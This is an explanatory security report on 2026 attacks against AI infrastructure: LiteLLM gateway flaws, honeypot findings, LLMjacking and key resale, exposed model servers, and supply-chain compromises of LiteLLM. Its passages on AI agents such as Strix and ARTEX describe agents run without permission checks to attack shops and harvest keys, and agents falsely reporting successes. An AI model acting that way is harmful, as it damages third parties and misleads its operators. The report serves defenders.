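Obsidian Security combined three flaws in LiteLLM, starting with CVE-2026-47101, to turn a default low-privilege account into an administrator and then run code on the gateway server. It gives the combination a CVSS score of 9.9. Version 1.83.14 contains the complete fix, and The Hacker News dates its release to 2 May. Obsidian published its findings on 15 June. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* pointed out that servers updated only as far as 1.83.7 to stop the command flaw were still open to this attack.

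In October 2026 the security firm Check Point drew attention to two more flaws. The first, CVE-2026-35029, let any user, even one with read-only access, reach the endpoint that changes the gateway's settings. An attacker could overwrite the administrator's username and password, read files on the server, or make the gateway load the attacker's code.

CVE-2026-59823 is a server-side request forgery, like LiteLLM's earlier CVE-2024-6587. A user could redirect requests that contain the provider's key, so the owner of the receiving server gets the key without having to break into the gateway or the provider. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives this flaw a score of 5.3, against 8.7 for the first. For an organisation whose gateway holds expensive keys, 5.3 probably understates the possible loss.

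The two flaws reported in October were already fixed in current versions, so they mainly affected operators who had not updated for about half a year. Check Point names 1.83.9 as the first safe version for both, and its number places it between releases of 19 April and 2 May. For CVE-2026-35029, the maintainers' advisory in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) gives an earlier safe version, 1.83.0. ITPro and TechRadar describe what an attacker could do with the flaws but report no attacks.

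An operator needs at least LiteLLM 1.84.0 and Starlette 1.0.1 to close every flaw in the table. Brandefense reports in *AI Gateway Exploitation* (2026) that attackers have also published poisoned versions of LiteLLM, most recently 1.107.0 in October, so the newest release is not automatically safe.

### What Wiz recorded in 90 days

Wiz published its honeypot study on 27 August 2026. Its decoys imitated services including LiteLLM, Ollama (a model server), ChromaDB (a database for AI applications), and the agent tools Flowise, LangChain and Langflow. Wiz groups the activity into attacks on MCP functions, prompt injections against agents, and what intruders did after getting in.

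On the LiteLLM decoys, attackers used the connection test to install a cryptocurrency miner, a program that earns money for the attacker with the victim's computing power. They submitted settings for a fake MCP server, including a command that downloaded and started the miner. The command then sent back a correct MCP reply, so LiteLLM reported a successful test. The attackers received the output of their commands in the description of a fake tool. The command also deleted the downloaded files while the miner kept running in memory, so an administrator who checked only the test result and the disk would have found little.

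Wiz does not explain how these attackers met the flaw's requirement for a key. They may have used the Starlette flaw, or they may have guessed the key, since some of the decoys ran with LiteLLM's default master key.

Attackers who used the default key asked the model behind the gateway to state its name. Wiz thinks they wanted to find out which provider was paying for the requests before deciding whether to steal the key, use up the account's allowance (which Wiz calls LLMjacking) or leave. This explanation is plausible, but the requests show only that the attackers checked which model they had reached.

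Other attackers on the decoys looked for the master key in memory, because a LiteLLM server may not store it in any file. They tried to read the variable that holds it from LiteLLM's Python modules, and searched the places where LiteLLM usually keeps its configuration. Intruders on an ordinary web server, by contrast, usually look for password files and cloud credentials in standard places. Wiz concludes that the attackers, or whoever wrote their tools, knew LiteLLM's internals.

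Wiz describes this as extracting the key from the running program. However, the command it reproduces starts a new Python process, which would normally load its own copy of LiteLLM and have no access to the gateway's memory. The example is good evidence of what the attackers wanted, but it does not show that they got it. Microsoft provides better evidence that intruders can collect keys from a running gateway, because it found that this had happened on the compromised LiteLLM server it investigated. Because a gateway has to keep provider keys in usable form while it runs, removing them from files gives limited protection once an intruder can run code as the gateway.

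The study supports the claim that some attackers prepare specifically for LiteLLM, but it cannot show how common such attackers are. Wiz does not report how many decoys, attackers or successful attacks there were, or give counts for each service, so readers cannot tell whether LiteLLM attracted more attention than Ollama or Flowise. Wiz also does not compare the decoys with servers unrelated to AI. It sells products that detect this activity, and it chose which sessions to describe.

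### Did the Qilin group use the LiteLLM flaws?

Wiz also says external researchers have linked the combined use of the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws to Qilin, a group that supplies ransomware to affiliates who carry out the attacks. Wiz does not name the researchers or report seeing Qilin on its own decoys.

The earliest published claim linking the LiteLLM flaw to the Qilin ransomware group appears to be in *Top 7 Things to Know About the LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Exploit*, from June 2026. CybelAngel, the firm that published it, sells monitoring of external threats. The article says that the KEV listing "tags this vulnerability to the Qilin ransomware group", but CISA's listing does not link the flaw to Qilin. Its field for known use in ransomware campaigns is marked "Unknown", and still was in the copy that GCVE updated on 4 November. CybelAngel's only argument for the link is that a gateway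 would suit Qilin's methods, and it offers no incident, malware sample or victim as evidence.

The claim probably came from confusing two entries. On 8 June CISA also listed CVE-2026-50751, a flaw in a Check Point remote-access product. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway flaws* links at least one attack on that product, with medium confidence, to a Qilin affiliate. SC Media's *CISA adds Check Point VPN bug to list of exploited vulnerabilities* also connects the affiliate to the Check Point flaw. A notice from NTHU (2026), a university in Taiwan, lists the two entries one after the other, with ransomware use marked "Unknown" for LiteLLM and "Known" for Check Point.

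The security firm Indusface later included the Qilin link in its timeline of the LiteLLM attacks, and Wiz repeated it in August, but neither added evidence. Qilin may have attacked LiteLLM servers, but there is no good public evidence that it did.

### RAGFlow and Kestra

Microsoft's report of 26 August also covers intrusions into Kestra, which runs automated workflows, and RAGFlow, which retrieves documents for a model to use in its answers. Like LiteLLM, both hold credentials. The intruders on these two systems had narrower aims than the one on the LiteLLM server, who had collected secrets, copied data from the database, installed a miner and arranged to keep access.

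Kestra's flaw, CVE-2026-49869, has a severity score of 10.0. The developers wanted one configuration page to be readable without a login, but the login filter checked only the end of the requested address. Other addresses with the same ending also got through, so a stranger could create and run a workflow. Versions 1.0.45 and 1.3.21 contain the fix. Brandefense explains that Kestra's official installation file also gives the software control over Docker, the system that runs it in a container. An intruder can use that control to take over the whole machine and the other containers on it. Attackers have used the flaw to open remote command sessions and install miners, according to FireCompass' *Weekly Report* (2026). CISA listed the flaw on 2 September.

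The intruder in RAGFlow wanted credentials. Brandefense says the intruder got in through CVE-2026-24770, a flaw in versions up to 0.23.1 that lets an uploaded archive write files outside its intended folder. Brandefense labels its attack code as a reconstruction, so its account is better evidence of how the flaw works than of what this intruder did.

The intruder then changed RAGFlow's startup files so that the software captured model provider keys as administrators entered them. Cyber Security News, summarising Microsoft's findings, reports that the malicious code could load again whenever the service restarted. An administrator who replaced a stolen key without first removing the code would have given the intruder the new key.

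## What do attackers do with exposed model servers and stolen keys?

LLMjacking is the use of someone else's model access or AI server without permission. The attackers who asked Wiz's decoys which model they had reached may have been preparing for LLMjacking, but they had to get into a gateway first. Many others can do it without a software flaw, by finding a model server that requires no login or a key that its owner left in a public place, and then sending requests as any customer would.

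LLMjacking is named after cryptojacking, the use of other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Google expects criminals to prioritise LLMjacking over cryptojacking.

### From an open server or key to a resold subscription

An attacker first has to find an exposed server. Model servers usually answer on well-known network ports, and search engines such as Shodan and Censys list the machines that do. Cohen and Fogel (2026), who work for Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, report in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* that attacks begin within hours of a server appearing in those listings. Amazon found that the median time before someone contacted a new decoy in its MadPot network fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy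 rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026).

Attackers find keys in code repositories, configuration files and cloud storage. In one intrusion that Sysdig analysed, the attacker found working Amazon credentials in public storage folders. The attacker then took over 19 identities in the victim's account, ran models at the victim's expense and rented graphics processors for training. Other thieves trick people into handing over access. One group set up a fake portal for joining a community of AI users, where visitors pasted in data that contained an active access token. The token let the attackers in without the password or the second login step.

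The next step is to check what the key or server can reach. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes how he and a colleague put decoy Amazon cloud credentials in files on decoy servers. The credentials alerted them when someone tried to use one. Over six days, an operator using machines rented from Google's cloud took 53 of the credentials. Within ten seconds of each theft, the operator tried to run the cheapest generative model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models.

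Attackers can check that a stolen key works by sending a request to the cheapest model, which adds almost nothing to the owner's bill. Google's investigators found that one group collected keys from public code repositories and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. The provider also has little evidence of the theft because, as Red Sky Alliance points out, a request made with a stolen but valid key looks the same as one from its owner.

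Defenders therefore look for unusual sequences. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* raises an alert when someone uses a long-lived key to list the available models and then calls one of them within 15 minutes. A developer trying out the service might do the same, so an alert is only a reason to investigate.

Finally, the attacker uses the access or sells it. Google often found that one group broke in and another sold the access, through services Google calls LLM Mixers. A mixer is a model gateway that runs on stolen keys. When a victim revokes a key, the seller needs another, which is probably why one such service, Jet Night, has announced several outages to its customers.

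Jet Night sells unlimited AI access for about $60 a month, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026). Google says comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250 and concludes that Jet Night can only make a profit with stolen keys. Google also found an attacker who was supplying the service with stolen keys. This is stronger evidence than the low price, which is weak evidence on its own because legitimate companies also sell at a loss to gain customers.

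### Who pays, and how much

When an attacker uses a stolen key, the provider bills the key's owner. A self-hosted server has no per-request bill, but its owner pays for the hardware and electricity and has less capacity left for legitimate users. Some self-hosted servers also forward requests to paid models, so their owners can be billed for those requests as well.

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) describes several cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated that year in finance, retail, technology and transport. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before the attackers lost access. The subheading of TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says such bills can build up "in minutes", a stronger claim than Google's. These cases were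 serious enough for the victims to call in investigators, so they are a poor guide to the typical loss.

A worked example shows how a bill can grow this large. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. The example uses these prices, with no discounts or spending limit, and requests of 20,000 tokens that each get a reply of 1,000 tokens.

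| Use of the stolen key | Requests in 24 hours | Cost per request | Day's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one request a minute | 1,440 | $0.125 | $180 |
| A reseller's customers, ten requests a second | 864,000 | $0.125 | $108,000 |

A single thief could go unnoticed for weeks at the first rate. Resale produces the second rate, which is close to the daily charges Google reported. At these prices, Jet Night's monthly fee would pay for only 480 requests, which supports Google's view of how the service makes money.

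The attacker who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left one organisation with nearly $1 million in charges. The calls averaged almost $2 each, about 16 times the cost in the example. Either the model was more expensive or the requests were much longer, perhaps because they came from coding agents, which resend much of their earlier work with each request.

Revoking a stolen key may not end the intrusion. Google found that some intruders had created extra accounts to keep their access, and had disguised one as an internal tool for reducing bills.

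### Two decoy studies from the same winter

GreyNoise, which sells data on internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. It found two campaigns with very different aims in these sessions.

In one campaign, the senders used server-side request forgery against Ollama, which can download a model from an address that the caller supplies. They supplied their own addresses and waited to see whether the server would contact them. The requests came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, but 99% had the same technical fingerprint, which suggests a shared tool. GreyNoise thinks the senders were probably security researchers or bounty hunters, because they confirmed their results with a standard research service. This assessment deserves some trust because GreyNoise sells threat data and has little to gain from calling a campaign harmless.

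The other campaign began on 28 December. Over eleven days, two IP addresses produced 80,469 sessions, or 88% of the total, and tested for at least 73 models. These included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude models, which do not run on an ordinary Ollama server. GreyNoise therefore thinks the senders were looking for badly configured servers that pass requests on to paid accounts. They asked trivial questions, such as how many states the United States has, probably to identify the model without attracting attention.

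GreyNoise attributes this campaign to a professional attacker who was building a list of targets, because both addresses had a history of attempts to exploit more than 200 known flaws. That history makes an innocent purpose unlikely, but GreyNoise saw only the checking step and did not see anyone use or sell access.

Cohen and Fogel link the same kind of checking to a marketplace that sells access to models. Pillar Security's decoys recorded about 35,000 sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers describe three roles in the operation, which they named Bizarre Bazaar. A network of bots scans the internet for open model and MCP servers. On average two to eight hours later, machines that the researchers link to the marketplace test those servers by trying placeholder keys and judging the quality of the answers. The marketplace then sells access to more than 30 model providers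 at discounts of 40% to 60%. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts PayPal and cryptocurrency.

The scanners are less clearly linked to the market than the tests are, because their link depends on timing. Cohen and Fogel acknowledge that the sellers may only be watching public scan results, in which case the scanners could belong to someone else.

Cohen and Fogel attribute the 35,000 sessions to several attackers, so that count doesn't measure the size of this operation either. By late January, a separate campaign looking for MCP servers made up 60% of the traffic. The people behind that campaign seem to have wanted access to companies' files and databases more than free use of a model.

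The two studies probably overlap. Cohen and Fogel advise defenders to block a range of addresses that they tie to the marketplace, and one of the two addresses in GreyNoise's second campaign is in that range. That address alone sent 30,514 sessions. The match doesn't prove that the same people ran the marketplace and the campaign, because hosting companies rent neighbouring addresses to different customers. If they did run both, GreyNoise recorded checks by the marketplace's operators, and adding the two studies' totals would count some of their activity twice.

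Attempted attacks have since become far more common. Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). Attempts against all other technologies rose by 80% over the same period. As with the Langflow decoys, these are counts of attempts, so the number of attackers may have grown much less.

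### Borrowed models that run other attacks

Some attackers use an open model server to power an attack on someone else. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes nearly 10,000 attack attempts recorded on decoy model servers, gateways and agents. Zenity sells security for AI agents and builds its detection rules from these recordings.

In one case, an attacker connected Strix, an AI agent for security testing, to a decoy and directed it at a live French online shop. The agent's instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was steering it. Zenity does not report whether the attack harmed the shop.

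Zenity could see all this because an agent has to send its model the instructions and a record of earlier steps whenever it needs a decision, and whoever controls the model server can read them. Another attacker exposed his own work this way when he accidentally sent a session of OpenAI's coding agent Codex through a decoy. The session contained a scanner for open LiteLLM gateways and the results collected so far.

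Others only wanted free computing. One group ran a workflow with five agents, and when its paid credit ran out, its software switched to the decoy as a backup. On a real server, this use would mainly raise the owner's costs. The Strix case is more serious because the owner would have unknowingly helped attack another company.

Zenity's decoys also attracted attempts to exploit a LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-40217, within five days of its disclosure. An intruder in one of Google's incidents exploited the same flaw, making this one of the few techniques seen against both decoys and victims.

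Amazon found attackers using stolen model access to steal more of it. In November 2026, Moses reported for Amazon that the company's decoys had received requests from AI agents between 3 October and 5 November. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for security testing, and their requests included their working memory. In the most prominent campaign, the agents searched for exposed AI applications, copied the API keys they found, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that the pooled keys then supplied the model access the search required.

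The operators told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order, prefer companies' live sites to personal projects, and grade each credential by what it gave access to. The agents gave priority to gateways. According to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*, they relied on default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed configuration files and known flaws, including CVE-2025-3248, which Langflow's developers had fixed in 2025.

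The captured records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on systems outside its monitoring, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. An agent can report a success that never happened, so the records are better evidence of the operators' plans than of the number of stolen keys. Amazon did directly observe the agents sending their own work to its decoys, so the agents were running at least partly on model access they had no right to use.

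### How many servers answer without a login?

Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* reports an internet scan by Intruder, a firm that sells monitoring of exposed systems. Intruder searched public logs of security certificates for website names that suggested AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm", and found about two million hosts with around a million exposed services.

| Software | What it does | Exposed installations | Open without a login | Share |
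|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs models | More than 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow | Builds agents | More than 300 | 25 | About 8% |
| Flowise | Builds agents | More than 2,650 | 92 | About 3% |
| Open WebUI | Chat interface | More than 12,000 | 24 | About 0.2% |

To test Ollama, Intruder sent "Hello" to servers that listed a model and counted the replies. The true share of open servers in the sample may be higher than 31%, because a server can fail to reply for reasons other than requiring a login, such as running out of memory. Marr acknowledges that the sample is narrow. It includes only servers with descriptive names, and servers on home connections often have no name.

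Some replies came from assistants set up for health advice or for managing a company's cloud systems. Marr also counted 518 models on the Ollama servers that were actually connections to well-known commercial models. The senders in GreyNoise's second campaign appear to have been looking for such connections.

Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* found 18% of servers open in September 2025, and Marr therefore believes the problem is growing. But Cisco searched Shodan, so the two percentages describe different groups of servers and do not establish a trend. Attackers evidently have thousands of servers to choose from, but nobody has a reliable total. Cisco found 1,139 Ollama servers, and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* counted 12,269 in February 2026. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, found more than 25,000 in April 2026 using the same query as Cisco. Part of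 the increase over Cisco's count is because Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama.

A missing login also makes every other flaw in the software easier to exploit. LeakIX argues that strangers will be able to exploit any future flaw in Ollama on these servers, even one that would normally require an account. About 1,000 of the servers it found were running versions with a known flaw that lets an attacker take control. Many people run Ollama in a container with the default settings, which give the software full administrator rights inside the container.

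A flaw that discloses memory, such as CVE-2026-7482, can expose confidential prompts and replies even if a model server stores no history, because the server has to keep them in memory while it works on them. Marr sees no immediate risk to conversations on an open Ollama server because Ollama does not store messages, but that does not protect them from a memory leak. Installing a corrected version removes that risk, but strangers can still use the model.

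### Is a missing login the maker's fault or the operator's?

Marr mostly blames the software's makers. Intruder's researchers read the source code of several AI products and found that many do not require a login by default, and that some log every visitor in as an administrator. Setup examples contained fixed passwords, which operators tend to copy.

A maker can reply that its software was never meant to be reachable from the internet. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Ray, an open-source framework that spreads computing work, such as model training, across a cluster of machines. Anyone who can reach Ray's job-submission interface can run code on the cluster without logging in (CVE-2023-48022). Ray's maintainers dispute that this is a vulnerability, because Ray exists to run submitted code and its documentation tells operators to keep it inside a controlled network.

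In March 2024, the security firm Oligo reported a campaign of attacks on Ray clusters. In November 2025 it described a second, in which attackers used exposed clusters to mine cryptocurrency and to spread to other clusters.

The maintainers have a reasonable argument for relying on network security instead of a login. A firewall keeps strangers away from all of the software, including its undiscovered flaws, whereas a login protects only the parts that check it. Langflow and LiteLLM both had login checks that attackers could bypass. Requiring a login inside a closed cluster also means distributing credentials to many machines, with little benefit if the network is secure. But an operator who puts such a cluster on the internet removes the protection its design depends on.

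A maker can change a default once, while thousands of operators each have to notice the danger. In Intruder's figures, the share of open servers ranges from 0.2% for Open WebUI to 31% for Ollama, which suggests that the choice of software matters a great deal and that careless operators are not the whole explanation. Hobbyists may be more common among Ollama's users, but differences between users are unlikely to account for a gap of that size.

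If a vulnerability scanner leaves out an entry because it is labelled disputed, the operator of an exposed cluster gets no warning. Srivastava feared something similar for Langflow's users.

IBM, by contrast, accepted that Langflow's automatic login was a vulnerability and fixed it. The difference is partly justified, because Langflow's developers had to expect strangers to reach it, whereas Ray's could more reasonably expect a closed network when they designed it. That justification became weaker once attacks showed how many operators ignore the advice. In late 2025 Ray's developers added a token login in version 2.52 but left it off by default.

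## How have attackers reached AI users through trusted software and services?

In a supply-chain attack, an attacker reaches victims through software or services they already trust, so the attack can reach people who have no exposed server and have leaked no key. Attackers reached LiteLLM's users this way in March 2026 and again in October, by publishing malicious versions of the package. Both times, people who installed the newest version within a certain period got a program that copied their credentials.

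Both attacks also stemmed from an exposed credential. Aqua Security, which makes the scanner Trivy, knew of a leak before the March attack but had not fully contained it. LiteLLM's staff knew before the October attack that a key had leaked but never revoked it.

### March 2026: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM's developers used a scanner called Trivy to check their code for known flaws. It ran in their build system, the automated service that tests each change and prepares new releases. A build system needs credentials, and a program that runs inside it can often read them. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains that the build system was not set to use a specific version of Trivy, so it could pick up a malicious version automatically.

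According to Trend Micro (2026), someone exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's build system in late February and stole an access token that belonged to an Aqua service account. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and started replacing its credentials, but the replacement took a few days and Aqua did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua later said that an attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the new secrets during those days.

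On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. It also changed the version tags, which are labels that each point to one state of the code, in Trivy's components for GitHub, where many developers store code and run build systems. In one component, TeamPCP redirected 76 of the 77 tags to code that stole credentials, so even a project that had deliberately stayed on an older version could get the malware. The compromise is listed as CVE-2026-33634, which identifies code that an attacker planted rather than a programmer's mistake. CISA added it to its KEV catalogue and gave federal agencies until 9 April to act, according to Help Net Security.

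TeamPCP used the same methods against Checkmarx, another security firm, on 23 March. At 10:39 UTC the next day, the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, the public repository from which developers install Python packages. They uploaded 1.82.8 the same way soon afterwards. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

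The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that ran the code whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malware looked for data including cloud tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. The malware also tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster, and installed a backdoor that let the attackers send more programs.

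Callum McMahon, a researcher at the AI company FutureSearch, raised the alarm about LiteLLM, though he had not chosen to install it. *Anatomy of a supply chain attack* (2026) recounts that he was testing an MCP plugin for Cursor, an AI code editor, and the plugin installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The malware had a bug that made it start new copies of itself without end, so his computer ran out of memory and stopped responding. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that better-written malware would have gone unnoticed. Someone else might eventually have found the malware without the bug, but the bug probably shortened the attack.

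The malicious packages did not affect people who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs. The developers had pinned the image's dependencies to exact versions, and the build did not use the malicious packages.

LiteLLM has confirmed which versions were malicious and when they were available. It is less certain about the cause, but its notice says it believes the attack started with Trivy and that someone may have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. Outside researchers support the connection to Trivy. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that Rami McCarthy of Wiz linked LiteLLM's build system to the Trivy attack. TeamPCP had boasted on Telegram about a new target with more than 35,000 GitHub stars before researchers identified it as LiteLLM. Endor Labs, which sells software supply-chain security,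 found that the servers and methods matched TeamPCP's earlier attacks.

### The estimate of 2,500 organisations

The best-known estimate of the March attack's reach came in August, when Hudson Rock, a firm that sells data on stolen credentials, linked a 153 GB archive taken in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains. These included domains of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK, another threat-intelligence firm, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*.

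An archive of stolen files is better evidence than a count of downloads, because it shows that data left somebody's machine. However, a company's domain can appear in the archive even if the malware never ran on its computers, for example because a contractor's laptop held a login for one of the company's systems. One company can also own several domains, and the archive may contain only part of what the attackers took. The figure of 2,500 is therefore best read as the number of organisations whose data or logins may have been exposed, not the number of corporate networks that attackers entered.

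### October 2026: a malicious release with a valid signature

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the new safeguards, including a private repository for releases, signed container images and a rule that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. On 21 October, an attacker still got LiteLLM's pipeline to build, sign and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

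The company's final account appeared two days later. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a mistake in May:

1. On 27 May, someone committed a configuration file to one of the company's public repositories. It contained the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
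2. On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token from it. The agents needed a token to propose changes to code. The one they had belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation, so it gave the attacker control of every repository.
3. The attacker added workflows to internal repositories that copied secrets out of the build system. These included the GitHub tokens of two engineers.
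4. The attacker tried to make the release process fetch its source code from a different repository, but could not get the change approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.
5. On 21 October the attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

GitHub's two-step login did not help, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has completed both steps and does not ask for them again. The rule about the office laptop was not in force either, because LiteLLM had relaxed it earlier that week so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token anyway. They think the attacker used separate accounts to leave fewer suspicious log entries.

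LiteLLM had given a different explanation on the day of the attack. It had found an unfamiliar user account in an internal LiteLLM deployment that was open to the internet, and it believed the attacker had taken the engineers' tokens from that deployment's logs. It suspected that the attacker had got in through a recently patched software flaw. The company had also seen Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, include a user's GitHub token in a response in some situations, and a gateway that records responses would store the token.

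Many articles still repeat that version. LiteLLM has since said that some of its early assumptions were wrong or incomplete, and it treats the report of 23 October as the definitive record. According to that report, the attackers got in through the unrevoked key and obtained the engineers' tokens from secrets in the build system. The company no longer gives tokens in logs as the cause of this attack, though they remain a risk for other gateway operators.

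Jensen and Wang say they are confident of the sequence of events, but they work for LiteLLM, and investigators had less to check because the attacker had used a stolen account to delete workflow records. Still, the two blame the company's own mistakes more heavily than the first explanation did, which makes their report more believable. They do not identify the attacker. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, says Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP since the March attack, but reports no link between the group and the October release.

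The signature on the October release was genuine, but a signature confirms that a particular pipeline produced a file, and the attacker had switched the pipeline's source code to a different repository. That repository was called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs by one hyphen from the real BerriAI/litellm. The code under the release's tag in the real repository was clean, so a user who read it would have found nothing wrong. The build records for the container image named the false repository, and an automatic check of that field could have stopped the installation.

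Users of the container image, who had been safe in March, were exposed this time. Three general-purpose tags, including the one for the latest version, pointed to the malicious image for 154 minutes. Customers using LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were not affected.

### What the October malware took

Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) describes malware that steals cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI providers. Socket, which sells protection against malicious packages, found seven builds of the compromised release for macOS, Linux and Windows. As with version 1.82.8 in March, the malware ran whenever Python started.

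The malware searched for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. On machines that ran LiteLLM as a gateway, it also tried to copy provider credentials from the gateway's database. Socket cautions that this code shows the attacker's intent but does not prove that the copying worked on any particular gateway. A second component regularly checked a file on GitHub for the address of more code to run. The file was empty when Socket looked on 21 October, but the attacker could have filled it later.

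About four and a half hours after the theft, Wiz saw the attacker begin testing some of the stolen Amazon credentials and checking which models the credentials could reach through Bedrock. In a few cases, the attacker also listed the users and permissions in the victim's account. Wiz links the model checks to LLMjacking. This explanation fits Jensen and Wang's finding that the attacker had mainly looked for keys to model providers inside LiteLLM.

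### How many people installed version 1.107.0?

Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, and the malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, or 104 minutes. A week has 10,080 minutes, so a rough estimate of the downloads in that time is:

23,000,000 ÷ 10,080 × 104 ≈ 237,000

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of version 1.107.0, roughly a fifth of that estimate. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) says the figure comes from ClickPy, a service that publishes PyPI's download data. A gap is expected because the weekly total covers every version of LiteLLM, including older ones that some projects have pinned, and because downloads vary with the time of day. The estimate therefore covers all LiteLLM downloads from PyPI during the attack, and Wiz's count is the better guide to how many were malicious.

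Neither number counts victims. Repeated automated downloads inflate both, as do security firms and mirror sites that collect new packages without running them. The numbers can also be too low, because a company may download a package once and install it on many machines, and PyPI's figures exclude container images. Martin writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but this comes too close to equating downloads with users. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach connected with the release.

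These measures differed widely in the March attack. LiteLLM then had about 95 million downloads a month, or an average of roughly 88,000 in 40 minutes. Hudson Rock's archive pointed to 2,488 corporate domains.

LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed version 1.107.0 on an internet-connected computer to assume that the attacker had their credentials. The advice is sensible because users cannot easily rule out a theft, but it does not show how many users had credentials stolen.

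### Where AI came into other supply-chain attacks

In an attack through trusted software or services, AI can be the target, if the attacker wants access to models; the route, if the attacker reaches victims through an AI product; or the tool, if a model carries out part of the attack. One attack can combine these roles.

| Case | What the attacker wanted | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Computing power | Route |
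| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Deletion of files and cloud resources | Route and intended tool |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Customer records and credentials | Route |
| Nx, August 2025 | Developers' credentials and cryptocurrency | Tool |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | E-mails | Route |
| Malicious OpenClaw skills, early 2026 | Passwords and cryptocurrency | Route |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Credentials of many kinds | Route |
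| Mistral AI's package, May 2026 | Code execution on developers' machines | Route, among many other packages |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Credentials, especially for model access | Target and route |

**Packages from AI companies.** Ultralytics makes software that recognises objects in images. In December 2024 an attacker used its popular AI package to reach many computers, publishing two versions that installed a cryptocurrency miner, a program unrelated to AI. The company removed them and released a clean version, but users soon reported two more malicious releases, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*.

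AI was even more incidental to an attack in May 2026. Attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main public repository for JavaScript, and of two packages on PyPI, one of which was Mistral AI's package for calling its models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that LiteLLM users were safe because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads the package.

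**Salesloft Drift** is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It records those conversations in each company's account at Salesforce, which stores customer records. To connect, it uses an OAuth token, which lets one service act in another without the user's password. Google reported on 26 August 2025 that an attacker had used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys.

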